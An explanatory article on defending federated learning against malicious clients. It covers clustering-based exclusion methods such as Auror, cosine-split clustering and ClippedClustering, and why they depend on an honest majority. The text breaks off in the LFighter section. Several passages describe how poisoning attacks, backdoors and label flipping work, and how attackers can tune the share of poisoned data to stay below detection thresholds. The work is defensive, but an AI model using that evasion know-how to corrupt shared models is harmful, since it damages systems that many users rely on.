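# Splitting client updates into two groups to exclude malicious participants in federated learning, and why it needs an honest majority

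## Why would a server throw away some of the updates it receives?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. Clients may be phones or organisations such as hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into one shared model. Researchers at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016. By 2019, Google was using the technique in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its "Hey Siri" voice classifier, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

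Keeping the data with its owners protects their privacy, but it also means that the server cannot check the updates they send, and some clients may send harmful ones on purpose. One family of defences splits the updates from each training round into two groups, usually with k-means clustering, then keeps the larger group and discards the smaller. Keeping the larger group assumes that more than half of the clients are honest.

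### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) set out the standard procedure, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, which can be treated here as a long list of numbers (its parameters). Each of these clients adjusts the parameters little by little so that the model makes fewer errors on the client's own examples. The client then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends the difference, called its update, to the server. The update is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving how far and in which direction local training moved that parameter. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and starts the next round from there.

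Write w for the current model and u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the updates of n clients. The new model is then

w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

McMahan and colleagues weight each update by the number of examples used to compute it, so a client with 2,000 examples counts twice as much as one with 1,000. This is the same as a plain average when every client has the same number of examples. An aggregation rule is any procedure that combines the updates from one round into a single change to the model, and averaging is the simplest one.

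Each update is a long vector. A small network for reading handwritten digits in the same paper has 1,663,370 parameters, so each of its updates has that many entries. For federated learning on phones, Avent and colleagues give typical ranges of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A federation of organisations is much smaller, typically with 2 to 100 clients, most of which take part in every round.

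### Why the server cannot check the data

The training examples never leave the client. The data that McMahan and colleagues had in mind included everything people type on their phones, including passwords, and organisations may face legal limits on sharing their records. So when an update arrives, the server has only a vector and no data to check it against. It cannot repeat the client's training or look through the examples for wrong labels, as an engineer with all the data in one place could. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server also has no control over what data a client trains on.

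Updates carry traces of the data. McMahan and colleagues note that with some simple text models, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed. A server that mined updates for these traces would defeat the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, so some systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates. The server then cannot compare clients, so it cannot single any of them out. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, examined 14 federated learning platforms and found that more than half of the industrial ones do not use secure aggregation. On those platforms, the server can examine each update individually.

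### What malicious clients want

The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates attacks on machine learning that make a system unreliable for its other users (availability attacks) from those that make it produce the errors the attacker wants (integrity attacks).

An attack on a federated model's availability usually aims to lower its accuracy on all classes. A crude way for a client to do this is to reverse the sign of every entry in its honest update, which moves the model towards more errors. The client can also use label flipping, which means training on examples that it has deliberately mislabelled. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) tests a version that reverses the order of the labels, so with ten digits, every 0 becomes a 9, every 1 becomes an 8, and so on. An attacker with a narrower aim can relabel only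 one class, and the model may then learn to confuse that class while it handles the others well.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into the model. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". Later, anyone who puts the same mark on a picture of a green car can get the model to label it a bird. A backdoor can also work without a mark, if the model learns to label any green car a bird. Accuracy on everything else stays high, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem. The updates that plant a backdoor can also look much like updates from honest clients.

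Attackers also differ in what they tamper with. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its training examples and then follows the normal training procedure. In model poisoning, it puts arbitrary numbers in the update. Poisoned data also reaches the server as an altered update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, and a defence that examines updates can address both. The literature often speaks of "Byzantine" clients, a term from distributed computing for participants that may send anything, whether out of malice or because of broken hardware.

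### How far one client can move the average

If nine honest clients send an update of 1 for a parameter and one malicious client sends −100, the average is (9 − 100) / 10 = −9.1. The parameter decreases sharply, even though nine of the ten clients sent a small increase.

The malicious client can also make the average equal any number t by sending 10t − 9, because (9 + 10t − 9) / 10 = t. To get 5, it sends 41. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client can make the result equal any vector it likes. Weighting clients by the size of their datasets therefore doesn't prevent this.

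The proof makes the strong assumption that the malicious client knows what all the others are sending, but a decent guess works nearly as well. Suppose the malicious client expects the other nine updates to add up to 9 and they add up to 10. The average then misses the attacker's target by only 0.1, because the server divides the error by ten too. Guessing is easier late in training, when the model has nearly settled and the honest updates roughly cancel out. Raj and colleagues describe attackers who exploit this by sending one enlarged update, which can replace the shared model with a model of the attacker's choosing.

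Statisticians measure this kind of fragility with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from where it should be. Li and colleagues note that the breakdown point for the average of n updates is 1/n. A single malicious client can therefore make the average fail, even though this is the smallest possible malicious share (m/n, where m is the number of malicious clients).

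Malicious updates can do damage without being large, so it isn't enough for a server to reject only the updates that are far too large, such as a −100 among nine 1s. If seven clients send 1 and three send −2, the average is (7 − 6) / 10 = 0.1, and training slows to a tenth of its proper pace. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, likewise found that a small number of bad machines sending moderate, hard-to-detect values could significantly reduce performance.

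Most platforms nevertheless offer little beyond simple aggregation. Chen and colleagues list no security guarantee for 11 of their 14 platforms, and they attribute the slow uptake of defences to complexity, added computation and the need for extra infrastructure. They also think researchers have tended to overstate the danger. When they re-ran well-known attacks under more practical conditions, several lost their effect or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, which would make them easier to notice. These results are a good reason to doubt that every published attack would work on a deployed system, but averaging remains just as vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the malicious values well.

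### Comparing updates with one another

Without data to check, the server can still compare the updates with each other. Two measures do most of the work.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. For the updates (3, 4) and (6, 8), the differences are 3 and 4, so the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5.

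Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. The result ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, so these two updates have the same direction even though they are a distance of 5 apart. If a client sends (−3, −4) instead of its honest update (3, 4), the similarity between the two is −1.

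How much such a comparison can reveal depends on how similar the honest clients' data are. Client datasets are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each is a random sample from the same distribution. Honest updates then differ mainly because of random sampling, so an update far from the rest is suspicious.

Real client data are usually non-IID. Avent and colleagues write that the IID assumption "almost never holds in practice", and give the example of kangaroos, which appear only in Australia or in zoos. People also write the same letters with different slants, and some clients hold far more data than others. A client can therefore follow the training procedure faithfully and still send an odd update because its data are odd. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, name this as a main reason why malicious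 clients are hard to detect.

### Robust centres and exclusion

Because a few extreme updates can distort the average, a server can replace it with a robust centre, a point that stays near most of the updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the clients' entries for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest entries for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. If nine clients send 1 and one sends −100, all three methods give 1, provided the trimmed mean drops at least one entry at each end.

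The other response is to identify suspect clients, leave out their updates and average the rest. Parsa and colleagues describe this as giving the excluded clients a weight of zero in the average. Sorting the updates into two groups and discarding one is a defence of this kind.

A server that excludes exactly the malicious clients can keep everything the honest ones sent, which is useful when data are non-IID. Suppose that three of ten honest clients have pictures of kangaroos and send 5 for a parameter that helps to recognise them, while the other seven send 0. The average is 1.5, so the model learns something about kangaroos, but the median is 0, so it learns nothing from that parameter. Krum discards even more, because it uses one client's update as the whole result of the round.

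Exclusion depends on the server identifying malicious clients correctly. If the server misses the client that sent −100, that client's update enters the average in full and the result is −9.1 again, whereas the median would have changed little. If the server drops an honest client by mistake, the round loses whatever was particular to that client's data. Exclusion also has difficulty with unusual data. Li and colleagues compared eight aggregation rules, including one that clusters the updates, under five attacks. All of them did significantly worse on non-IID data, and some failed even when no client was malicious.

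The server's options for dealing with a suspected client also depend on the setting. In a federation of hospitals, the server can identify each member and could bar one that keeps sending harmful updates. Phone systems typically use no client identifiers, and a given phone will probably take part only once in training a model, so the server has to assess each round's updates separately. Blanchard and colleagues note, directly after their proof, that giving the malicious client a weight of zero would cancel its influence, if the server can tell which client that is.

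## How does splitting the updates into two groups expose the malicious ones?

A two-group split relies on malicious clients acting alike. If several of them want the shared model to make the same mistake, their updates tend to resemble one another and differ from the honest ones. The server can then look for a gap between two groups of updates without knowing what a harmful update looks like.

K-means sorts a set of points into k groups, where the user chooses k. Here the points are updates and k is 2.

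### How k-means splits a set of updates

Suppose the server puts the updates into two groups, A and B, whose means are a and b. K-means scores this split by taking the squared Euclidean distance from each update to the mean of its own group and adding up the results:

J = (sum of ‖uᵢ − a‖² over the updates in A) + (sum of ‖uᵢ − b‖² over the updates in B)

A low J means that each group sits tightly around its mean, and the best split is the one with the lowest J.

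The same goal can be written in a way that makes its use against attackers clearer. Let T be the sum of the squared distances from every update to the overall mean. However the server splits the updates,

T = J + (|A| × |B| / n) × ‖a − b‖²

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of updates in the two groups. T doesn't depend on the split, so making J small is the same as making the last term large. That term grows with the square of the distance between the two means. It also favours groups of similar size: with ten clients, the factor |A| × |B| / n is 0.9 for one client against nine and 2.1 for three against seven. K-means is therefore good at finding a sizeable bloc of clients that have moved away from the rest together, as the clients in a coordinated attack often do. It is less likely to single out one odd client, unless that client is very far away.

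With ten clients there are only 511 ways to form two groups, so a computer could try them all. With 100 clients there are about 6 × 10²⁹. Servers instead use a shortcut that Stuart Lloyd devised at Bell Labs in 1957:

1. Pick two starting centres, often two of the updates themselves.
2. Assign each update to the nearer centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the updates assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no update changes groups.

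Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase J. Step 2 moves an update only if the other centre is nearer, and step 3 places each centre at the mean of its group, which is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the group's updates. The procedure therefore always stops, but it may stop at a split that is not the best one.

### Ten clients and one parameter

Seven honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0 for some parameter, and three malicious clients send −1.0, −1.1 and −0.9. The honest values average 1.0, but all ten average (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4, so plain averaging moves the parameter less than half as far as it should.

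Suppose the server picks two honest values, 0.9 and 1.2, as its starting centres. The point halfway between them is 1.05, so 1.1 and 1.2 go to the upper centre and the other eight values, including the three malicious ones, go to the lower centre. The means of these groups, 1.15 and 0.21, become the new centres, and the halfway point moves to 0.68. All seven honest values lie above it, so they now form the upper group. The centres move to 1.0 and −1.0 and stay there. J falls from 7.11 after the first pass to 0.12 at the end.

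K-means doesn't identify which group is malicious, so the server has to decide which one to trust. Under the size rule, it keeps the group of seven and discards the group of three, which is correct only because most of these clients are honest. The larger group's average is 1.0, exactly what the honest clients alone would have produced. The coordinate-wise median of all ten values is 0.95, which is nearly as good. When the honest clients agree this closely, excluding the malicious ones gains little over using a robust centre such as the median.

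Starting k-means from any two different values in this list would have led to the same split, but with other data the result can depend on the starting centres. Suppose three malicious clients send −1, four honest clients send 1, and three honest clients with unusual data send 2.5. Starting from −1 and 1, k-means separates the malicious clients from the rest, and the larger group averages 1.64, the true honest average. Starting from 1 and 2.5, it separates the three unusual clients from everyone else, so the larger group contains all the malicious clients and averages 0.14.

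The first of these splits has the lower J (3.86 against 6.86), so a server that runs the algorithm from several starting points and keeps the result with the lowest J will probably find it. The server can also choose better starting points with k-means++, which picks the first centre at random from the updates and the second with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the first. In the ten-client example, if the first centre is an honest 1.0, the second has a more than 99% chance of being malicious.

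When each client contributes only one number, the server can always find the best split. It sorts the n numbers, tries each of the n − 1 places to cut the list and takes the cut with the lowest J. Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D*, describe fast exact methods for any number of groups in one dimension. They note that the general problem is NP-hard in two or more dimensions, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

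With k = 2, the algorithm returns two groups even if every client is honest, and a better search does not change this. Without the three malicious clients in the example, a best split of the other seven puts 0.8 and 0.9 in one group and the remaining five values in the second. A server that always discarded the smaller group would lose two honest clients. The distance between the two centres is a useful warning sign, since it is only 0.21, compared with 2.0 when the malicious clients were present.

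### Auror

In 2016, Shen, Tople and Saxena, in *AUROR*, used this distance to decide when a split was worth acting on. They were working on what they called indirect collaborative deep learning, which is federated learning in all but name, with random noise added to each update to protect privacy. Their defence, Auror, is an early version of the two-group method, and it clusters each parameter separately instead of whole updates:

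1. For each parameter, the server takes the values that all the clients sent during the first 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and runs k-means with k = 2.
2. If the two centres are further apart than a threshold, the parameter is "indicative". The threshold is 0.02 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.0045 for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.
3. On each indicative parameter, the server marks any group with fewer than n/2 clients as suspicious.
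4. A client that is in the suspicious group on more than 50% of the indicative parameters counts as malicious.
5. The server excludes the malicious clients and trains the model again without them.

The threshold in step 2 removes the many parameters on which an attack has no visible effect. In one test, 30% of the clients tried to make the model read 7s as 8s. The two groups' averages stayed close together throughout the first 10 iterations on one weight in the first hidden layer, but were clearly apart on one parameter of the final layer. Auror found 64 indicative parameters in this test, all of them in the final layer, which turns the network's internal signals into a choice of digit. If no parameter passes the threshold, the server excludes nobody, so the method can handle a round in which all the clients are honest.

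The vote in step 4 protects honest clients that occasionally land in the wrong group. In the same test, two honest clients were in the suspicious group on 3 of the 64 indicative parameters. A server that checked only one of those three parameters would have excluded them, but 3 out of 64 is about 5%, far below the 50% limit. However, the votes aren't independent, because many parameters in the final layer respond to the same images. An honest client with odd data could therefore land in the suspicious group on many parameters at once.

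Auror's threshold and timing both limit where it can work. Shen and colleagues write that the right threshold depends on the distribution of the training data, and the two thresholds they use differ by a factor of more than four. They could inspect both datasets in full, which a server in federated learning cannot do. Auror also checks clients only once, early in training, and then bars those it flags. This won't work in most phone systems because the server cannot recognise a returning client. A client that behaved honestly during the first 10 epochs would also pass the check and could attack later.

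### How well Auror worked

Shen and colleagues tested Auror with 30 clients, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were malicious. In the digit tests, each client had 2,000 images. A malicious client copied its images of one digit until they made up all 2,000, and labelled them as a different digit. In the traffic sign tests, each client had 1,300 images, and the malicious ones relabelled, for example, bicycle crossing signs as wild animal crossing signs.

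Without a defence, these attacks made the model give the attackers' chosen answer for 65% of the images of the targeted digit when 10% of the clients were malicious, and for 96% when 30% were, averaged over all pairs of digits. Overall accuracy was 86% without an attack and fell by an average of 9 percentage points with 10% of the clients malicious and 24 points with 30%. Traffic signs were harder to attack, but with 30% of the clients malicious, the model still misclassified 79% of the bicycle crossing signs as wild animal crossing signs.

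Auror detected 100% of the malicious clients on both datasets at all three malicious shares, which ranged from 10% to 30%. After retraining, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. Accuracy on digits was 0, 1 and 3 points lower than in attack-free training as the malicious share rose, and accuracy on traffic signs did not measurably drop. At a 30% share, the retrained digit model learns from 42,000 images instead of 60,000, so a small loss is expected.

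These results are strong, but the malicious clients were easy to spot. A client whose 2,000 images all show the same digit will send an unusual update even if every label is correct. So the tests don't show whether Auror can distinguish a client that mislabels its data from an honest client with a lopsided dataset. The survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) lists Auror as suitable for IID data but not for non-IID data. The attackers also only tampered with their training examples. A client that writes its own numbers into the update has much finer control over how far each parameter moves, and could try to keep every change below the threshold.

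### Attacks that stay below the threshold

Shen and colleagues tested whether attackers could escape detection by weakening their attack, such as by using fewer malicious clients. With one malicious client among the 30, Auror caught it every time on digits. On traffic signs it caught the client 60% of the time, but evading detection gained the attacker little, because the attack succeeded on only 3% of the targeted signs and lowered accuracy by 1 point.

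The other way is for each malicious client to mislabel only part of its data. The following table gives the average results when malicious clients tried to make the model classify 5s as 3s.

| Malicious share | Data each one poisoned | Malicious clients detected | Attack success | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 33% | 21% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 21% | 2 |
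| 20% | 14% | 0% | 34% | 3 |
| 20% | 18% | 100% | 38% | 2 |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 45% | 3 |
| 30% | 14% | 74% | 54% | 4 |
| 30% | 18% | 100% | 69% | 5 |
| 30% | 20% | 100% | 68% | 5 |

The success rates seem to describe the model before the server excludes anyone. One attack succeeded 68% of the time even though Auror caught every malicious client, whereas attacks on the retrained models in the main tests succeeded less than 5% of the time. The timing doesn't matter for the row with a 20% malicious share and 14% poisoned data, where the attack succeeded 34% of the time, because Auror detected none of the malicious clients and the server would have excluded none of them.

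Shen and colleagues describe this as "only 34%" and conclude that attackers who evade Auror cannot achieve their goal. They are right that evasion weakens the attack, since undefended attacks with the same malicious share and fully poisoned data succeeded 91% of the time on average across all digit pairs. An attacker would also have to judge the threshold well, because raising the share of poisoned data from 14% to 18% adds only 80 images per client but increases detection from 0% to 100%.

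But a model that reads a third of all 5s as 3s is still harmful. Ordinary confusion between the two digits can explain only a little of this, since the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time once the malicious clients were gone. The loss of accuracy is small because the attack affects only one digit, which also makes the attack harder to notice. About a tenth of the test images are 5s, so misreading 34% of them lowers overall accuracy by about 3 points, which matches the loss in the table.

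The traffic sign results do not support the claim that an attack becomes useless as soon as it becomes hard to detect. With a 20% malicious share, clients that poisoned 90% of their data were always caught, and their attack had a success rate of 22%. When they poisoned 50%, detection fell to 33% and the success rate was 31%, so poisoning less data did not weaken the attack. The results vary too much to draw conclusions from the difference in success rates, which ranged from 1.6% to 57.8% at 90% poisoning. Auror forces attackers to be more careful and usually makes them less effective, but an attacker who accepts a success rate of about one in three can get past it.

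### Represent, split, choose

Auror and later two-group defences share three steps. The server represents each client by one or more numbers, splits the clients into two groups according to those numbers, and chooses which group to keep. Auror represents each client by its value for a single parameter, splits the clients with k-means, and keeps the larger group. It repeats this for many parameters and counts how often each client falls in the smaller group.

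Many defences use a simpler version. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two, MODEL and DPFLA, that split all the updates into two groups with k-means and treat the larger one as benign. They tested DPFLA on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 20 clients, of which up to 10% sent malicious updates in any round. Under an attack originally designed for news recommendation systems, accuracy was 40.1% with plain averaging and 81.4% with DPFLA, compared with 81.5% for DPFLA under no attack. Two subtler attacks with the same share of malicious clients evaded DPFLA and reduced its accuracy to around 40%.

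*FedSV* (2025) represents each client by its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much a participant contributes to a joint result. Its version of k-means adds a fixed penalty for each group, so the server forms a second group only if this lowers J by more than the penalty. In the ten-client example, splitting the clients into two groups lowers J by 8.4. With only the seven honest clients, it lowers J by 0.06. With any penalty between these two figures, the server would split the clients in the first case but not in the second. The penalty serves much the same purpose as Auror's threshold, and the server again has to choose its size.

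In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) wanted outsiders to be able to check that a server had followed the rules when excluding clients, which is only practical if the calculations are simple. They represent each client by the cosine similarity between its update and the mean of all the updates, both rescaled to remove differences in length. The basic system splits the clients at a fixed similarity, and an optional extension finds the cut with one-dimensional k-means. The server then keeps the clients with the higher similarities, even if they are the smaller group. In the ten-client example, the mean is positive, so every honest client has a similarity of 1 and every malicious client has a similarity of −1. The method still needs an honest majority, because the mean would be negative if enough of the clients were malicious.

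Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, train a model to recognise malware in network traffic. Some clients unknowingly train on traffic from infected devices, so their updates are harmful but not deliberate attacks. Kamiguchi and Nishio represent each client by the distance between its trained model and the shared model it started from. Instead of using k-means, they fit two bell curves to these distances, which allows one group to be more spread out than the other. They keep the group with the smaller average distance.

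Comparing the same training with and without exclusion isolates the effect of the split. With 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, exclusion raised the best F1 score (a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1) from 0.630 to 0.823 on one dataset and from 0.948 to 0.969 on another. A model trained centrally on clean data scored 0.876 and 0.973.

Distance works here because contaminated data push a client's model further from the shared model than clean data do. It would fail on the ten clients in the earlier example, because distance is the length of a client's update and ignores its sign. The honest clients' distances range from 0.8 to 1.2, which includes the malicious clients' range of 0.9 to 1.1. Cosine similarity separates the two groups perfectly, but it ignores length, so a client that sends 50 instead of 1.0 still has a similarity of 1.

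## What should the server compare: whole updates, directions or selected layers?

Clustering can separate clients only if the numbers representing them differ. Real updates have thousands or millions of entries, so the server can represent a client in many ways. An attack that stands out in one representation may be invisible in another, as in the ten-client example.

### Whole updates

The simplest choice is to compare entire updates. This can work well when an attack changes most of the parameters, such as by reversing the sign of every entry. But if the attackers only want the model to classify cats as dogs, they may make large changes to only a few parameters. Random differences between honest clients in the other parameters can then hide the attack.

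Suppose that updates have 10 million parameters, and that honest clients' values for each parameter follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Malicious updates vary in the same way, except that the attack adds 1 to each of 1,000 parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates averages 20,000,000 and typically varies by about 9,000 by chance. The average distance between an honest and a malicious update, also squared, is only 1,000 higher, which is well within that variation. If the server compares only the 1,000 affected parameters, the squared distance between honest updates averages 2,000 and typically varies by about 90, while the attack still adds 1,000 to the average.

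K-means averages out some of this noise by comparing group means, but not enough when there are few clients. If three of ten clients are malicious, the correct split lowers J (the sum of squared distances to the group means) by about 2,100 more than an arbitrary split does on average. But J differs by several thousand between possible splits by chance, so the split with the lowest J will probably be wrong.

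Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) saw a similar effect in real updates in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*. They reduced each update to two coordinates and plotted the results. With a digit-recognition model of about 22,000 parameters, even a plot of whole updates separated the 30 label-flipping clients among 100 from the honest ones. With ResNet18, an image classifier of about 11 million parameters, a plot of whole updates did not separate the six label-flipping clients among 20. All the clients had IID data, so unusual honest data cannot explain the difference, but the two tests used different images as well as different models.

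Jebreel and colleagues point out that a network's early layers mostly detect features that many classes share, so mislabelling one class changes them little. Many parameters are also redundant. The errors used to train an early layer depend on all the later layers, which mixes the effect of the attack with everything else the client is learning.

### Grouping updates by direction

*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) groups clients by the directions of their updates. It is mainly about honest clients that no single model can suit. In one of its examples, the clients train a model to judge whether faces are attractive, but half of them find glasses attractive and half find them unattractive. The server separates the two halves so that each can train its own model.

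A short calculation explains why direction reveals this kind of conflict. A client's gradient is the vector of parameter changes that would increase its error fastest, and its update points roughly the opposite way. Suppose there are two kinds of client with average gradients g₁ and g₂, which hold shares a₁ and a₂ of the data. Training one model on all of them stops making progress when the weighted gradients cancel:

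a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ = 0, so g₁ = −(a₂ / a₁) g₂

Either the gradients for the two kinds of client are both zero and the model suits every client, or they point in exactly opposite directions. In the second case, the cosine similarity between two clients' gradients is 1 if the clients are of the same kind and −1 if they are of different kinds.

This assumes that each client has enough data for its gradient to be close to the average gradient for its kind of client. Sattler and colleagues tested this with 20 clients of four kinds, each with a different pair of labels swapped. On the MNIST digits, as few as 20 examples per client were enough to keep clients of the same kind together, but on the CIFAR-10 photographs it took about 500.

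Clients that deliberately mislabel their data have the same sort of conflict with honest ones. Sattler and three colleagues applied clustered federated learning to this problem in *On the Byzantine Robustness of Clustered Federated Learning* (2020). The *Federated Learning* page of Fraunhofer HHI, where the method originated, describes it as reliably detecting Byzantine clients and removing them from training.

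In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the server first calculates the cosine distance between every two updates:

d(uᵢ, uⱼ) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

where uᵢ · uⱼ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. The distance runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The server then forms two groups by average linkage:

1. Put each client in a group of its own.
2. For every two groups, average the cosine distances between the clients in one and the clients in the other.
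3. Merge the two groups with the smallest average distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only two groups remain.

Finally, the server keeps the larger group and averages its updates.

For example, suppose five clients send two-parameter updates that point at 0°, 10°, 40°, 170° and 190°. The updates at 0° and 10° are closest, at 0.015 apart, so the server merges them first. Next it merges those at 170° and 190°, which are 0.060 apart. The update at 40° is an average of 0.184 from the first pair and much farther from the second, so the server adds it to the first pair. This leaves a group of three and a group of two, an average of 1.90 apart, and the server discards the smaller group.

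K-means starts from chosen centres and can move a client between groups as the centres shift. Average linkage has no centres, so it gives the same result every time (apart from ties), but it cannot undo a bad merge. It also lacks k-means' tendency to form groups of similar size, so it is more likely to separate a single odd client from everyone else. If that client is honest, any malicious clients remain in the larger group.

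The server can also use k-means to group updates by direction. If it first rescales every update to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two updates is exactly twice their cosine distance.

To avoid needless splits, Sattler and colleagues let the server divide the clients only if the average update is close to zero while at least one client's own update is still long, which means the clients' updates are cancelling each other out. This test suits clients with conflicting needs but is less useful as a defence, because by the time the average is close to zero, training has nearly finished and the attackers have already influenced the model. Li and colleagues' version instead splits the clients in every round.

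### When honest updates share a direction

How useful directions are to the server depends on what the clients send. Li and colleagues found that when honest clients with IID data trained for 50 steps before sending an update, their updates pointed in almost the same direction. When each client instead sent the gradient from a single small batch, the similarities between updates varied widely and many were negative, even with IID data. A single batch gives a noisy picture of a client's data, and some of that noise cancels out over 50 steps.

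According to the paper on the *MUDGUARD* defence (2022), cosine similarity becomes unsuitable once the model has converged, because even honest clients' updates then point in different directions. Sattler and colleagues found that the groups became easier to separate as training went on, but they kept every client in the average until the split, so the conflict between the groups persisted. If a server successfully excludes malicious clients from the start, the model approaches a point that suits the honest clients. Their gradients then largely cancel, and what remains of each may be mostly noise. Excluding malicious clients successfully could therefore make a defence based on direction less reliable later in training.

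### Capping the length of each update

Cosine similarity ignores length, so clustering by direction cannot separate nine honest clients that send (3, 4) from a malicious client that sends (300, 400). The average of the ten updates is (32.7, 43.6), almost 11 times as long as an honest update. Li and colleagues note that a step this long can carry the model past the low-error point it was approaching, and that an attacker can repeat this to stop training from converging.

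Their own defence, ClippedClustering, shortens long updates before clustering:

uᵢ ← uᵢ × min(1, τ / ‖uᵢ‖)

The cap τ is the median length of all updates the server has received, including those from earlier rounds. The server shrinks any update longer than τ to length τ, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter updates unchanged. In the example, a cap of 5 turns (300, 400) into (3, 4).

The median cap also depends on an honest majority. If five of 20 clients are malicious and send enormous updates, the median length for that round still lies between the tenth and eleventh shortest of the 15 honest updates. The attackers can raise the cap, but only within the range of honest lengths. If 11 of the 20 are malicious, they can set the median to any length they like. Because the cap draws on lengths from many earlier rounds, it may also be too high late in training, when honest updates are usually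 shorter than they were at the start.

Li and colleagues tested the method with 20 clients, five of them malicious. In the CIFAR-10 tests with federated averaging, all 20 clients trained a small image classifier in each of 600 rounds. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, when the clients had IID data. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Cosine split | Cosine split with clipping |
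|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.19 | 80.15 | 79.71 |
| Reversed honest average, at half length | 76.18 | 77.74 | 78.80 |
| Reversed honest average, at 100 times its length | 10.00 | 10.00 | 78.44 |
| Reversed gradient at each local training step | 10.00 | 10.00 | 78.01 |
| Label flipping | 69.45 | 75.61 | 63.07 |
| Values within the honest clients' normal spread | 78.10 | 78.12 | 77.73 |
| Random noise | 10.00 | 10.00 | 78.82 |

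Three attacks had reduced the model's accuracy to chance, and clipping prevented this in all three cases. Without an attack, clipping lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even though the server was shortening many honest updates.

The cosine split's failure against the long reversed updates is odd, because they point in exactly the opposite direction to the honest average and the server should have been able to discard them whatever their length. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the malicious updates. But clipping multiplies an update by a positive number, which leaves its cosine distances unchanged, so the server would split the same updates the same way with or without clipping.

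The most likely explanation is that the server sometimes split the updates wrongly, and that without clipping one such round could ruin the model. Clipping would not prevent wrong splits, but it would limit the damage. If all five malicious updates get through unclipped, the average of all 20 updates points the wrong way and is about 24 times as long as the honest average. If the server has already clipped them to a normal length, the average still points the right way and is about half as long as the honest average.

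Accuracy with clipping was only 63.07% under label flipping, lower than with the unclipped split or even plain averaging. When clients sent single gradients instead of training for 50 steps, clipping also did badly against the attack that stays within the spread of honest updates. In that test, also on CIFAR-10 with IID data, accuracy was 77.48% with the unclipped split and 10.00% with ClippedClustering. Limiting update length helps against attacks that rely on length, but it does little to expose others.

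*MUDGUARD* deals with length in two other ways. One is an adjusted cosine similarity that reflects length as well as direction. The other is to have clients send only the sign of each entry, so every update has the same length and an attacker can't make one longer. The server can then calculate the similarity of two updates by counting the entries where their signs differ.

### Why label flipping shows in the output layer

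A label-flipping attack may be hard to see in a whole update, but it strongly affects a few parameters that the server can identify. Jebreel and colleagues used this effect in LFighter, a defence they published in 2024.

The last layer of an image classifier has one unit, or neuron, for each class. It turns the neurons' outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. With the usual measure of error for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, the gradient for the output of neuron i is simply

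δᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class. The gradient for each weight leading into the neuron is δᵢ multiplied by the signal that arrives through that weight.

Suppose the model assigns a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse. For an honest client, the errors are 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse. For a malicious client that has labelled the picture "dog", they are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for dog and 0.1 for horse. The two clients' errors have opposite signs for cat and dog and are the same for horse.

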